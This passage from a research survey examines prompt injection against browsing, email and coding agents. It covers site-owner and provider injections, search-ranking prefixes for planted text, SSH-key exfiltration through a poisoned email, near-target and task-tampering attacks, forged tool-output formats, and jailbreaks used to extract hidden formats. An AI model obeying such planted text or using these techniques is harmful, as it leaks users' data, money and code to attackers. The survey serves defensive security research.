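The owner does better than the outsider in four of the five rows, by a wide margin with BrowserOS, but the outsider does better with SeeAct. Earlier studies left open whether ownership makes attacks more effective, and the gap between the two columns doesn't settle this because the type of page differs along with the attacker's access. Forms exist to collect information, so typing personal details into one is fairly normal for an agent, while posting them in a Reddit comment is not.

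Better injections also helped the outsider a lot. With handwritten text, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked to Reddit in 3 to 42% of runs, depending on the first site. When Wang and colleagues improved the text with an automated search, that rose to 31 to 73%. On the forms, the handwritten text already succeeded almost every time, so there was little left to improve. Owning the site may mainly save an attacker the effort of writing a clever injection.

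Google Forms also shows how easily an attacker can control a whole page. Anyone with an account can create a form and write everything in it, and the victim sees a familiar Google address. Giving the attacker in a test a whole page of this kind is therefore hardly a stronger assumption than giving them a comment.

### Can browsers restore the boundary?

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content the agent has read. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty, only to the listed origin if there was one, and not at all if there were two or more. This would stop the leaks in SOPBench, where the agent reads one site and writes to another, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two shops and then placing an order.

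Wang and colleagues try to avoid this with SOPGuard, which labels each piece of data with its origin and tracks which pieces went into the text the agent is about to write. If any of them came from another site, the browser asks the user to approve the action. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard cut the leak rate on SOPBench to zero. It did not measurably reduce the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks, and it increased running time by about 2 to 6%.

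SOPGuard has to rely on the agent's own model to trace where a summary or calculation came from, although GPT-5.4 and o3 did this accurately in tests. It also relies on the user to refuse a bad request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to older studies in which people overlooked or ignored browser warnings, and to evidence that frequent permission requests make people less careful. A shopping agent that asks for approval every time it copies a delivery address would train its user to approve requests without checking them.

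### Attacks that stay on one site

Another defence, *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses similar vocabulary for a different problem. It uses "cross-site prompting" to mean an injection that an outsider places on an honest site and that misuses the site's own features. In the paper's example, a review of a bow tie tells a shopper's agent to post the shopper's credit card details in a reply. The attacker owns no site, and the data need not come from another site. The term is modelled on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets hostile code to run on someone else's site.

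Prismata removes or disables the parts of a page that the user's task does not require. For example, a shopping agent could read reviews but could not reset the account's password. Villa and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, using an agent that ran GPT-5.4-mini. They did not test it with a commercial browser. Without Prismata, the agent interacted with three kinds of pop-up, meant to imitate those from advertising networks, in an average of 85.5% of cases. Prismata reduced this to 0.7%, but also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 29.9% to 26.6%. Villa and colleagues also ran an attack from WASP that changes the email address on the user's account. It succeeded in only 1 of 21 runs without the defence and in none with it, so that test provides very little evidence about Prismata's effectiveness.

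Prismata decides which text to distrust partly from headings and labels that the site's developers wrote, such as "Customer Reviews". A hostile owner controls those labels and could present an injection as part of the site's own navigation. Villa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the site is honest. SOPGuard makes no such assumption, because it checks where data came from and where it is going, regardless of who wrote the page. However, it would not stop an agent from deleting a project on the site the agent is already using. A browser that faces both hostile commenters and hostile owners needs both kinds of protection.

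### Tool and service providers

A tool's operator is in much the same position as a site's owner. The operator of a weather service, for example, can return any text to an agent that queries it, and already receives whatever the agent sends, such as the user's location. The operator would gain nothing by hijacking the agent to learn that location, but could gain access to the user's email if the agent can also read their mailbox.

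A provider may also want the user's business more than the user's data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies this in proactive agents, which offer suggestions without being asked each time. In the tests, the provider controls only text about its own product. It cannot see the user's data, give the agent new permissions or change the public facts about any product. The provider injects instructions for the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it to what the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps. These instructions contain nothing about the user, so the provider can use the same text for everyone.

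In each episode the user had to choose among three products, and the agent could make one proposal. GPT-5 played the assistant, and six models took turns as the user. The table gives the share of episodes in which the user explicitly chose the provider's product, averaged over the six user models.

| Test environment | Neutral product text | With the injection |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
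| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Much of the effect came from personal information that the provider never saw. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, an instruction to favour the product raised acceptance from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to relate the product to the user's needs raised it to 79.9%, and the full injection raised it to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues also showed simulated users edited versions of the same proposals. Making the proposals about twice as long raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while correctly matching them to the user's needs raised it to 90.7%. The simulated users rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration.

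These gains probably overstate how much the injection can mislead. The agent in PARE almost never connected the provider's product to the user's needs when the text was neutral, so the injection partly made it do something a good assistant would do for every product. In ProPerSim, the agent already made this connection in 36% of episodes, and the gain was the smallest of the three. The users were also simulated, and the provider's product always met their core requirements. A real user might end up with a worse or more expensive product, a much smaller loss than a stolen account.

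Still, the objection about the checkout form does not apply here. A provider does not already have the sale. The agent can draw on the user's private notes, which ordinary advertising cannot do, and the user may mistake its advice for a neutral recommendation.

### Where whole-page control is a serious assumption

Whether an owner has a reason to hijack an agent depends on what the agent can reach beyond the owner's page.

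| Deployment | What hijacking adds for the page's owner |
|---|---|
| Assistant that works only on one company's site | Very little, perhaps the parts of a request not meant for the company |
| Agent that browses the open web in a separate, logged-out browser | The request, whatever else is in its context, and influence over its advice |
| Agent in the user's own browser, with the user's logins | Data and actions on other sites |
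| Coding agent that reads outside pages and holds access keys | The keys, the code and the ability to change it |

In the first deployment, an attacker who owns the page gains almost nothing by hijacking the assistant. The page's owner is either the company, which already receives what the user types there, or someone who has broken into its systems and can take the data directly. The company learns nothing useful about its risks from a report that such an attacker can also fool the assistant. It should test against commenters, reviewers and sellers, who do gain something from hijacking it.

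A threat model for an agent in the user's own browser needs to include a hostile site owner. The user can send the agent to any site, links can take it to others, and a page that costs almost nothing to publish may let its owner reach the user's email. The same applies to the maintainer's coding agent if it follows links out of an issue while it has access to the project's keys.

A developer can move a product from the third row to the second by running the agent in a separate browser without the user's logins, as Trail of Bits recommends. The firm admits that this removes much of the convenience, because the agent can no longer use services where the user is logged in. The separate browser also wouldn't stop a provider from trying to influence a purchase, since the agent still has to read about the item for sale and give the user an assessment.

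## Will the agent ever read what the attacker planted?

An injection planted in a web page or a comment does nothing until an agent loads it. Most experiments skip this step by making sure the agent reads the injection. WASP sends its agent straight to the poisoned page. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents that call tools, the injection can be in the latest email, which the user then asks the agent to act on. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that search a collection built around a single malicious text, which therefore has no competition. In other studies it describes, the innocent user's request contains special words that the attacker chose in advance to retrieve the planted text.

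Researchers often have a good reason to ensure that the agent sees the injection. *RedTeamCUA* offers a setting that uses prepared actions to start the agent at the injection, so that an agent that fails to find the page isn't counted as safe. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studies the moment at which an agent decides to obey the injection. It replays recorded AgentDojo runs up to the first step with the injection in the context, then lets the agent continue from there many times. Runs without exposure would be useless for this. But the success rates from such designs are calculated as if exposure, the first step toward harm, were certain. That is a strong assumption when the injection is one document among millions.

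### How a search decides what the agent reads

An agent can't fit a whole mailbox or document archive into its context, so it searches for the few items that seem relevant. In the usual method, an embedding model turns every document into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and does the same with the query. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system scores each document by the cosine of the angle between the query's vector u and the document's vector v:

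sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Only the K documents with the highest scores enter the context, and K is often 5 or 10. An injection d therefore gets in only if

sim(E(q), E(d)) > s_K(q)

where E is the embedding model, q is the query and s_K(q) is the score of the Kth-best honest document.

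Suppose the maintainer's agent searches years of project discussions for reports of a crash on start-up, with K set to 5. A comment telling the agent to paste the access keys into a reply is not about crashes, so five honest crash reports will outrank it and the agent will never see it, however persuasive it is.

### A prefix that wins the search

Chang and colleagues measured how hard it is to get a planted text retrieved, using 11 standard collections that hold between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents on subjects such as finance and medicine. For each of 100 queries per collection, they planted one malicious text and checked whether it reached the top five search results. The text told the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". On its own, it never reached the top five in any collection.

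They then put a short prefix in front of the text, only to raise its similarity score. Their attacker cannot read the collection or the embedding model's weights, but can submit text to the embedding model and receive its vector, as any paying customer can. An automated search generates many short strings, scores them against the target query and concentrates on the kinds that score best. It needed at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model for each query, which cost $0.21 with models from OpenAI and Voyage AI and up to $0.76 with the most expensive model tested.

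With a ten-token prefix, the malicious text reached the top five results for 94% of queries on average. The rate was above 97% in eight of the 11 collections and lowest in MS MARCO, a collection of web passages (74%), and ArguAna, a collection of arguments (78%). Success depended on how well the legitimate documents matched the query, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, the fifth-best legitimate document scored about 0.82 for queries where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. The attack is therefore less likely to succeed on a question that many documents answer well.

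The zero for unaided injections probably overstates how hard it is to get planted text retrieved, because that text was unrelated to the queries. In a side experiment, Chang and colleagues planted false information on the subject of the question, with no prefix. It reached the top five results for 56% of queries in one collection, 46% in another and 100% in a third. They used the embedding model Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found abnormally easy to fool in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, so the rates might be lower with other models. Even so, planted text is far more likely to be retrieved when it covers the subject of the query than when it is only a command.

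### One poisoned email

Chang and colleagues tested whether retrieval leads to harm by building email assistants on the mailbox of a real Enron employee. They had a language model write ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask, such as how the firm checks deals and confirms them with brokers, and planted one email for each question. The most serious attack tried to make the assistant run a program that sends out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

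The table gives the results for GPT-4o with two versions of the assistant, a single agent and a team in which a coordinating agent passes work to separate agents for searching, writing code and running it.

| Planted email | Reached the top five | Keys leaked, single agent | Keys leaked, team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command only, placed in the context by the researchers | Assumed | 2% | 58% |
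| Command with the user's question copied in | 100% | 2% | 56% |
| Command with the ten-token prefix | 100% | 4% | 72% |
| Command with both | 100% | 2% | 80% |

The abstract gives the last result as "over 80%", slightly more than the results table supports. The single agent almost always refused to run the program. Chang and colleagues suggest that the team was so much easier to hijack because the agent that runs code receives only a teammate's request, without the email or the user's question. The headline result therefore depends on the team structure and on an old model at least as much as on retrieval.

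The 80% is also higher than the 58% for assumed exposure, and Chang and colleagues conclude that assuming exposure can underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it. But an attack using the same text can't succeed more often when the agent might miss the text than when it is certain to read it. The email in the last row is worded differently from the one in the first row, probably in a way that makes it look more like an answer to the user's question. Some of the gap may also be noise, since each rate comes from ten questions and five repetitions, and the results for assumed exposure had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

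Another of their attacks aimed to get a phishing link into an email that the assistant was drafting. When the researchers guaranteed exposure, GPT-4o included the link in 77% of runs. When the attacker had only copied the question into the planted email, the email reached the top five in 56% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected success rate of 43%, and the measured rate was 38%. A test that assumed exposure would therefore have reported about twice this attacker's real success rate. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 55%, and the measured rate was 51%. With the ten-token prefix, the email always reached the top five, so the remaining gap between GPT-4o's 66% success rate and the 77% with guaranteed exposure must come from the changed wording or from chance.

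In most of the email attacks, though, an attacker who knew the question could get the planted email into the top five every time just by copying the question into it, so adding the prefix did not increase exposure.

### How much of the question must the attacker know?

Chang and colleagues build each prefix for one query. They no longer assume that the agent will read the planted text, but they do assume that the attacker knows what the user will ask. This is more realistic only if users' questions are easier to predict than the contents of the agent's context. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that real queries are harder for an attacker to obtain than a sample of the documents.

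The attacker doesn't need to predict the exact search query. The email assistants often rewrote the user's question before searching, turning a full sentence about the number and types of deal discrepancies into "deal discrepancies report". A prefix built from the original sentence still worked. The researchers also tested prefixes on reworded versions of the queries in the 11 collections. Success fell by less than ten percentage points in most collections, but dropped to about 44% in a collection of COVID-19 research. Building the prefix from several wordings at once eliminated the losses.

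Ben-Tov and Sharif tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the user's query, using an attack that needs the embedding model's weights. Attackers who knew the exact query consistently got the planted passage to the top of the results. Those who knew only the topic and had a few sample questions about it could still do well. In one demonstration, a single passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of new questions on the chosen topic. Attackers who weren't targeting a particular topic found it much harder and had to plant many more passages.

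This last result corrects an earlier, more alarming one from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), which reported that ten passages could fool a search system on more than 90% of queries. That system used the embedding model Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models and found large differences in how easily they were fooled.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, varied how many words of a query the attacker knew. They searched 5,183 scientific abstracts using keyword matching combined with a simple vector method. For each query, they planted five documents containing some of its words and counted how often at least one reached the top ten results. On the 162 longer queries, two randomly chosen words were enough in 39.5% of cases, and four words, about 40%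 of the usable words in those queries, were enough in 89.5%. The researchers describe these conditions as stress tests, not estimates of how often real attacks occur.

The stranger on the issue page would do well by this measure, because anyone who searches a project's discussions for a crash will probably use the word "crash", the program's name and a word or two from the error message. A thief who wants the contents of one executive's mailbox but doesn't know what the executive is working on is in a much weaker position. At $0.21 a query, preparing for 1,000 questions would cost the thief $210, but the thief would also have to plant up to 1,000 emails, which somebody would probably notice.

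### Filtering the search results

A defender can try to keep planted text out of the results, which would protect the agent whatever the injection asks for. Chang and colleagues tested two simple methods besides rewording the query. The first removes random words from documents to break the prefix. Removing ten tokens had no effect, because most of the prefix usually survived. The second looks for unnatural writing by measuring perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts the text. Malicious documents had an average perplexity of 154, compared with 47 for honest ones, but a simple change by the researchers cut the malicious average to 14. They conclude that perplexity filtering fails. However, 14 is also far from normal, and they did not test a filter that also flags unusually predictable text, which might have caught these documents.

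They also did not test their prefix against systems that combine vector search with keyword search, or that use a second model to re-rank the results. They acknowledge both gaps, and many real systems have one feature or the other. Experiments by Sung and colleagues suggest what to expect from combined search. When the attacker knew the full query and copied it, planted documents reached the top ten for 100% of queries in one collection and 91% in another. Combining the methods therefore doesn't protect against copying, though it might still hinder a prefix tuned to fool an embedding model alone.

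Rejecting documents that repeat nearly all of the query's words stopped attacks that copied the query. Sung and colleagues warn that this rule matches the attack almost by definition. A stricter version, aimed at attackers who use only some of the words, can also reject many documents the user wanted.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, had more success with a filter that combines several signs: how relevant a page is, whether it looks written to game the ranking, and whether it seems to contain instructions. The filter cut the rate at which their crafted pages reached the top ten from 85–94%, depending on the search method, to 14–16%, and legitimate results hardly changed. However, the attackers did not adapt to the filter, and all four styles of crafted page had been used to develop it, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

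The same study shows that exposure does not always lead to harm. Zhou and colleagues took 104 cases in which the crafted page had reached the top five results and gave those results to two small language models. They confirmed no hijacks with or without the filter, although four cases in each condition remained unclear. The injected tasks were mostly harmless, and the models may have been too weak to perform some of them.

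### When the attacker chooses the recipient

Email removes much of the uncertainty because the attacker chooses the address it goes to, whereas a document in a public archive is found only when someone searches for it. Exploiting EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, began with an email to the victim. Calendar invitations are similar, since many calendars show an invitation before the recipient accepts it.

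The agent may never read an email that reaches the mailbox. If the user asks for a summary of recent messages, the agent reads the ones that arrived last. If the user receives 48 emails a day, spread evenly, and asks for a summary of the latest ten, the agent will read a given email only if the request comes within about five hours of its arrival. An attacker who misses that window can send another email. If the user asks about a subject instead, the agent searches the mailbox, and the attacker's email must compete with the others to be retrieved, as in any other collection.

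The email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues included both situations. In the easier levels, the user asked for a summary of the two or ten most recent emails. In the harder levels, the user asked about a subject the organizers had disclosed to contestants, such as "Project Zenith", and the assistant retrieved the ten most relevant emails.

Across all levels, nearly every email reached the assistant but fewer than 1% completed the attack, so retrieval was not the main obstacle for these contestants. Some teams used the subject line to make the email more relevant to the search and put the injection in the body. Against GPT-4o-mini, teams had the least success in the level with only two emails, where the assistant was certain to see the attacker's email. The contest doesn't show how well contestants would have done without knowing what the search was about.

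Through some channels, the agent reads the attacker's text automatically. Agent skills are packages of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the agent's system prompt includes a short description of every installed skill before the user asks for anything, whether or not the agent uses the skill. An attacker who writes that description doesn't need it to rank in search results. The difficult step is persuading the user to install the skill.

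### When the agent goes looking

Sometimes the user tells a web-browsing agent which site to visit, as the maintainer does by handing over an issue. The attacker's best plan is then to write where users already send their agents, such as in a comment on an open issue in a busy project. Even there, an agent can fail to find the injected text. In StakeBench, agents obeyed an injected review more often when they started at the review than when they started at the shop's home page.

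Otherwise, the agent uses a search engine and opens some of the results. The experiments above are weak evidence about this case, because the collection that Zhou and colleagues used has no links between pages, dates or information about a publisher's reputation, which web search engines use to rank pages. A new website also has to compete with established ones on the same subject, whereas an email planted in a mailbox competes with a few thousand others, and the search company tries to demote sites that manipulate its ranking. However, an attacker can choose an obscure question that few honest pages answer, where Chang and colleagues found the competition weakest.

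### How often do real agents meet an injection?

A brief search found no published measurement of how often deployed agents read injections. The closest study is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which examines how common injections are on the public web, who puts them there and how popular the affected sites are. The study covers the pages themselves, but exposure also depends on which pages agents visit.

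How often agents encounter injections could depend heavily on which pages carry them. Suppose that 1 page in 100,000 carries an injection and that an agent reads 20 pages per task (both numbers are invented). If agents visited all pages equally often, about 1 task in 5,000 would involve an injection. But agents, like people, return to the same popular sites, so one injected comment on a popular page could expose thousands of agents in a day, even though ten thousand poisoned pages that nobody visits would expose none.

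The companies that run agents are in the best position to measure how often agents read injections. They could take a random sample of tasks, run an injection detector on everything the agent read, and report the share of tasks with at least one injection. The result would be a lower bound, because detectors miss many injections that contain no explicit command.

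## Does the attacker know the user's task or see the agent's context?

An attacker who can predict the user's question has a better chance of getting planted text retrieved. This knowledge may also help after the agent reads the text, because a request that fits the task looks less suspicious. Outsiders can rarely read an agent's context directly, but they may know or guess four kinds of information about it.

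| Knowledge | Who could plausibly have it | What the stranger on the issue page has |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request | The user's colleagues, or anyone at all if the agent runs on a published prompt | Usually only a guess |
| The type of task | Anyone who knows what people use the page for | Fixing the issue, almost certainly |
| Private details, such as names, files and account numbers | People who deal with the user, such as suppliers, customers and staff | The maintainer's public username, but no private files |
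| The format in which the agent receives tools and pages | Anyone who can install the agent or read its code | The format of any agent on general sale |

An outside attacker can sometimes read the exact request given to the agent. For example, a software project might run an agent on every new issue and keep the agent's prompt in its public code. But when a maintainer types a request into an agent on their own computer, the attacker has to guess what it says.

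### Names, right and wrong

*AgentDojo* (2024) includes an early measurement of how much private details help an attacker. Its standard injection against GPT-4o addressed the model by name, claimed to come from the user, whom it also named, and told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. The paper also tested neutral wording and wrong names. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison with attacks meant to steal personal data.

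| Names in the injection | Success in 2024 | Success in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None ("the model", "the user") | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.8% |

In 2024, getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance in a set of 629 test cases, while a wrong name halved the rate. In 2025, the right names helped a little more and a wrong name did much less damage. In both years, an attacker unsure of the names would lose little by leaving them out, and should do so.

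These results are now mostly of historical interest. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 of AgentDojo's instruction attacks on GPT-5.2, and only 0.2% succeeded (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*). With a success rate that low, knowing the user's name is unlikely to help the attacker much.

### Writing for the exact request

An attacker who knows the user's request can ask for something very close to it. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call this near-target prompt injection. In one of their banking tests, the user wants the agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. An attacker using an ordinary injection tells the agent to change the user's password, while one using a near-target injection tells it to make the payment 51 or start it a day late.

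A language model writes these injections using the user's request, the material around the injection and a correct response to deviate from. For agent tasks, it also receives descriptions of the tools and some information about the starting state, such as a user's data in the test environment. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this is more information than the request alone. No commenter would have this information, though someone who can read an agent's published prompt might come fairly close.

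The table shows results on AgentDojo's tasks. Each figure is the share of injection positions where at least one of three injections worked. The researchers wrote all the injections in advance and did not adapt them to any model.

| Model | AgentDojo's own attacker goals | Incorrect near-target outcome | Harmful near-target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
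| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

On AgentDyn, a second set of agent tests, near-target injections caused an incorrect outcome at 16.5 to 43.4% of positions, while the benchmark's own attack goals succeeded at no more than 6.3%. Meta-SecAlign-70B was far more vulnerable to small changes than to unrelated demands, even though its developers trained it to resist prompt injection.

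These gaps don't measure how much knowing the request helps an attacker, because the experiment had no comparison group in which the generator wrote near-target injections without seeing the request. The goals and scoring also differ. Few attackers gain anything from a payment that starts a day late, and the rates are much lower for the harmful outcomes, which are closer to what an attacker might want. A near-target attack could succeed as soon as the agent made the specified tool call, while AgentDojo's own goals required a change in the environment. Gong and colleagues say they have not shown that an attacker with a fixed goal would succeed more often.

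The results are more informative about the models, because a model that almost never obeys a stranger's demand for a new password may still accept a stranger's correction to a payment. The people who would gain most from such a correction, such as the person being paid, often know about the payment anyway.

### Writing for a type of task

Most attackers have to write injections for a type of task rather than a specific one. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on four browsing agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They built a travel website, posted injections as visitors' comments, and asked the agents to do ordinary jobs such as summarizing the page. Unlike some laboratory testers, their attacker could not see the agent's reasoning.

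Each injection presented a harmful action as a way of doing the user's task better. One comment claimed the page was out of date and sent the agent to another site. Another promised a more complete summary to anyone who joined a video meeting, and the agent Do Browser joined it with the user's camera and microphone on. An attacker writing such a comment only needs to expect that some visitors will ask their agents for a summary.

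Shapira and colleagues ran some of these attacks 20 times each on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the Browser Use agent. Attacks that stopped the agent from working or sent it to another site succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials. Attacks that stole a file or posted on social media succeeded in 80 to 100%.

These rates come from old models, and the researchers sometimes reworded an injection slightly to make it work on a particular model. They report no controlled comparison with blunter versions of the same demands, so it is unclear how much the helpful framing contributed. They noticed that Operator raised fewer warnings when an injection recommended an action than when it ordered one, but they give no counts.

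The user's wording also mattered. Operator usually asked for confirmation before posting a comment, but when the user said they were going for coffee and wanted the summary handled "end-to-end", it posted an embarrassing comment in the user's name without asking. An attacker can't make a user phrase a request this way, but the attacker's comment on a busy page can stay there until some user does so.

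Evidence is mixed on how much less effective an injection becomes when the attacker writes it for many possible requests. WASP's injections diverted agents less often when they could refer to the user's request only as "your task", but Hofer and colleagues found that injections built for any task could work as well as those built for one.

### Knowing the decision but not the request

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, describes a more realistic attacker in unusual detail. The attacker is a legitimate participant in the user's affairs, such as a supplier, an outside contributor to a software project, or a buyer or seller in a dispute. They can write only where someone in that role normally writes, and must finish before the agent starts. They know the public workings of the system and which decisions their material is likely to inform,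 but not the user's exact request, records that someone in their role can't see, or other people's private information.

In one case, a buyer who received a damaged item submits evidence to an online marketplace. The refund authorized in the marketplace's own record is $899.99, but the buyer uses the evidence to argue for $1,074.99. The buyer hasn't seen the request to the agent, but knows that whoever settles the dispute will read the evidence and decide on an amount. If the attack works, the agent still settles the dispute but refunds too much. Zhang and colleagues call this task tampering.

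They classify a text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In the refund case, the user tells the agent that the order record determines the refund amount, so the buyer has no authority over it. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be a lie but not an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

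#### Why each attack comes with a suitable task

The buyer can't make the marketplace ask its agent about refunds. An employee might ask only for a list of open disputes, and the planted argument would then have no effect, however gullible the agent was. Each of the benchmark's 90 cases therefore pairs the attack with a task that reaches the targeted decision. If D is the event that the user's task reaches the decision, then

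P(success given exposure) = P(D given exposure) × P(success given exposure and D)

The benchmark measures only the last factor. The pairing, like guaranteed exposure in other tests, ensures that a low success rate doesn't just mean the attack never had a chance to work.

The other factor, the share of tasks the attack is relevant to, depends on what users ask for. In a made-up example, if 80% of the tasks in which an agent reads a buyer's evidence involve settling the dispute, an attack that works on 17% of those succeeds in 0.8 × 0.17, or about 14%, of all tasks in which the agent reads the evidence. A supplier's planted claim about a contract might be relevant to only 5% of the tasks in which an agent opens the document, so the same 17% rate would give less than 1%.

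Zhang and colleagues designed each task and attack together, which could have given the attacker too much insight. To prevent this, they listed what someone in the attacker's role would know and limited the injection to that information. In one case, the seller of a used camera wants to avoid refunding $2,799.99. The seller knows that the buyer has submitted test results and that the marketplace's public rules treat measurable defects differently from subjective complaints. The seller can therefore infer that someone will have to classify the buyer's tests, and can argue in advance that they are subjective. The user does ask the agent to make that judgment, in a request the seller never saw.

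#### Results by type of argument

For each case, the benchmark keeps the task and the harmful outcome fixed and varies the argument. The table uses the refund case as an example, but the success rates are averages over all cases and five models. They are reported with no defence and with a filter from a defence called DRIFT, which removes suspected injections before the agent reads them.

| What the injection targets | Argument in the refund case | No defence | DRIFT's filter |
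|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | The displayed amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
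| The current facts | The authorized refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these together | A combination | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Across all the attacks, success rates without defenses ranged from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1, with an average of 17.0%. None of the five models tested is among the strongest available now.

The filter works well against text that tells the agent what to do, but much less well against false facts, which look like ordinary evidence. In closer checks on two models, it completely removed 78 to 85% of attacks on the goal, but only 26 to 34% of attacks on the current facts or the meaning of a figure. The pattern held when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attacks to evade a separate detector.

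Defences that restrict the agent's tools helped little, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, left the average attack success rate at 15.4%. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, reduced it to 1.3%, but the agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without it. Repeating the user's request after every tool result lowered the attack success rate to 10.4% without reducing ordinary task completion.

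The benchmark doesn't include an attacker who knows the user's exact request, so it doesn't measure how much that knowledge would help. Its attack success rates may also be too low for some real deployments, because every test request identifies the record or procedure that should settle the matter. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted an attack, they cited that record or procedure about 99% of the time. A user who just asks the agent to sort out a dispute gives it less information to rely on.

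### Inferring what the agent sees

Some attacks depend on details of the agent's context that no outsider sees. Choi and colleagues show that an attacker can work out some of these in advance. In their attack, called agent data injection, the planted text is formatted like the trusted information the agent receives from its tools. The model treats part of the attacker's comment as something the tool reported, such as an author's name, a button's number or the result of an earlier check. The agent continues the user's task using this false information.

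Browsing agents often convert a page into a numbered list of text and buttons, and the model chooses a button by giving its number. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser number the items in order. An attacker can therefore predict the number of the "Buy Now" button without seeing the victim's session, and write a review that makes the number appear to belong to a harmless "Read More" button. When the model chooses that number to read the rest of the review, the agent buys the product. ChatGPT Atlas resisted this attack because it gives each item a random identifier.

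| Product | What the attacker wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | A click on a button of the attacker's choice | Succeeded |
| Antigravity | A click on a button of the attacker's choice | Succeeded |
| Nanobrowser | A click on a button of the attacker's choice | Succeeded |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A click on a button of the attacker's choice | Failed |
| Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | Running a stranger's command as if a maintainer had suggested it | Succeeded on all three |
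| Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | Accepting a malicious code change without reviewing it | Succeeded on all three |

These are demonstrations, without success rates for each product. By default, the coding agents asked the developer to approve the command or code change, so the attack also had to fool the developer. Choi and colleagues think it often would, because the agent uses the false information to explain its plan. Claude in Chrome also asked for approval, but without identifying the button it was about to click. The Hacker News reports no public record of real attackers using the method. Choi told the outlet that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid but had not told the researchers of any fix.

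The stranger on the issue page could attempt the command attack. The demonstration assumes a user who tells the agent to apply only a maintainer's fix, which is a sensible precaution. The stranger has to guess that the user will trust maintainers, and must also find a maintainer's name on the project's page and learn the format in which the agent receives comments. The three coding agents fetch comments with open-source tools from GitHub, so the stranger can look up the format.

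The imitation doesn't have to be exact. In tests on GPT-5.2 with records such as emails and calendar entries, the attack succeeded in 41.8% of cases when the imitation's punctuation was close to the real one and in 36 to 43% when it used various wrong marks. Imitating a whole record mattered more. Across six models, injections that did so succeeded in 31 to 43% of cases, compared with 12 to 20% for those that imitated only fragments.

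Some of the format is harder to obtain because the provider's servers add it out of sight. To fake the record of a code review, for instance, an attacker must know how the model's input marks earlier tool calls. Choi and colleagues used jailbreaks (conversations that lead a model to break its rules) to extract this format from the models, but they warn that this won't always work. Choi told The Hacker News that it had worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini with varying effort, and that a company's smaller models, which are easier to jailbreak, tend to use the same format as its larger ones. Hiding the format therefore seems more likely to delay an attacker than to stop one.

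### What an attacker still has to know

Not knowing a user's private details limits an attacker less than it seems to, because the attacker can often make the agent find them. For example, one injection in *AgentDojo* is an instruction to send the user's Facebook security code to the attacker.

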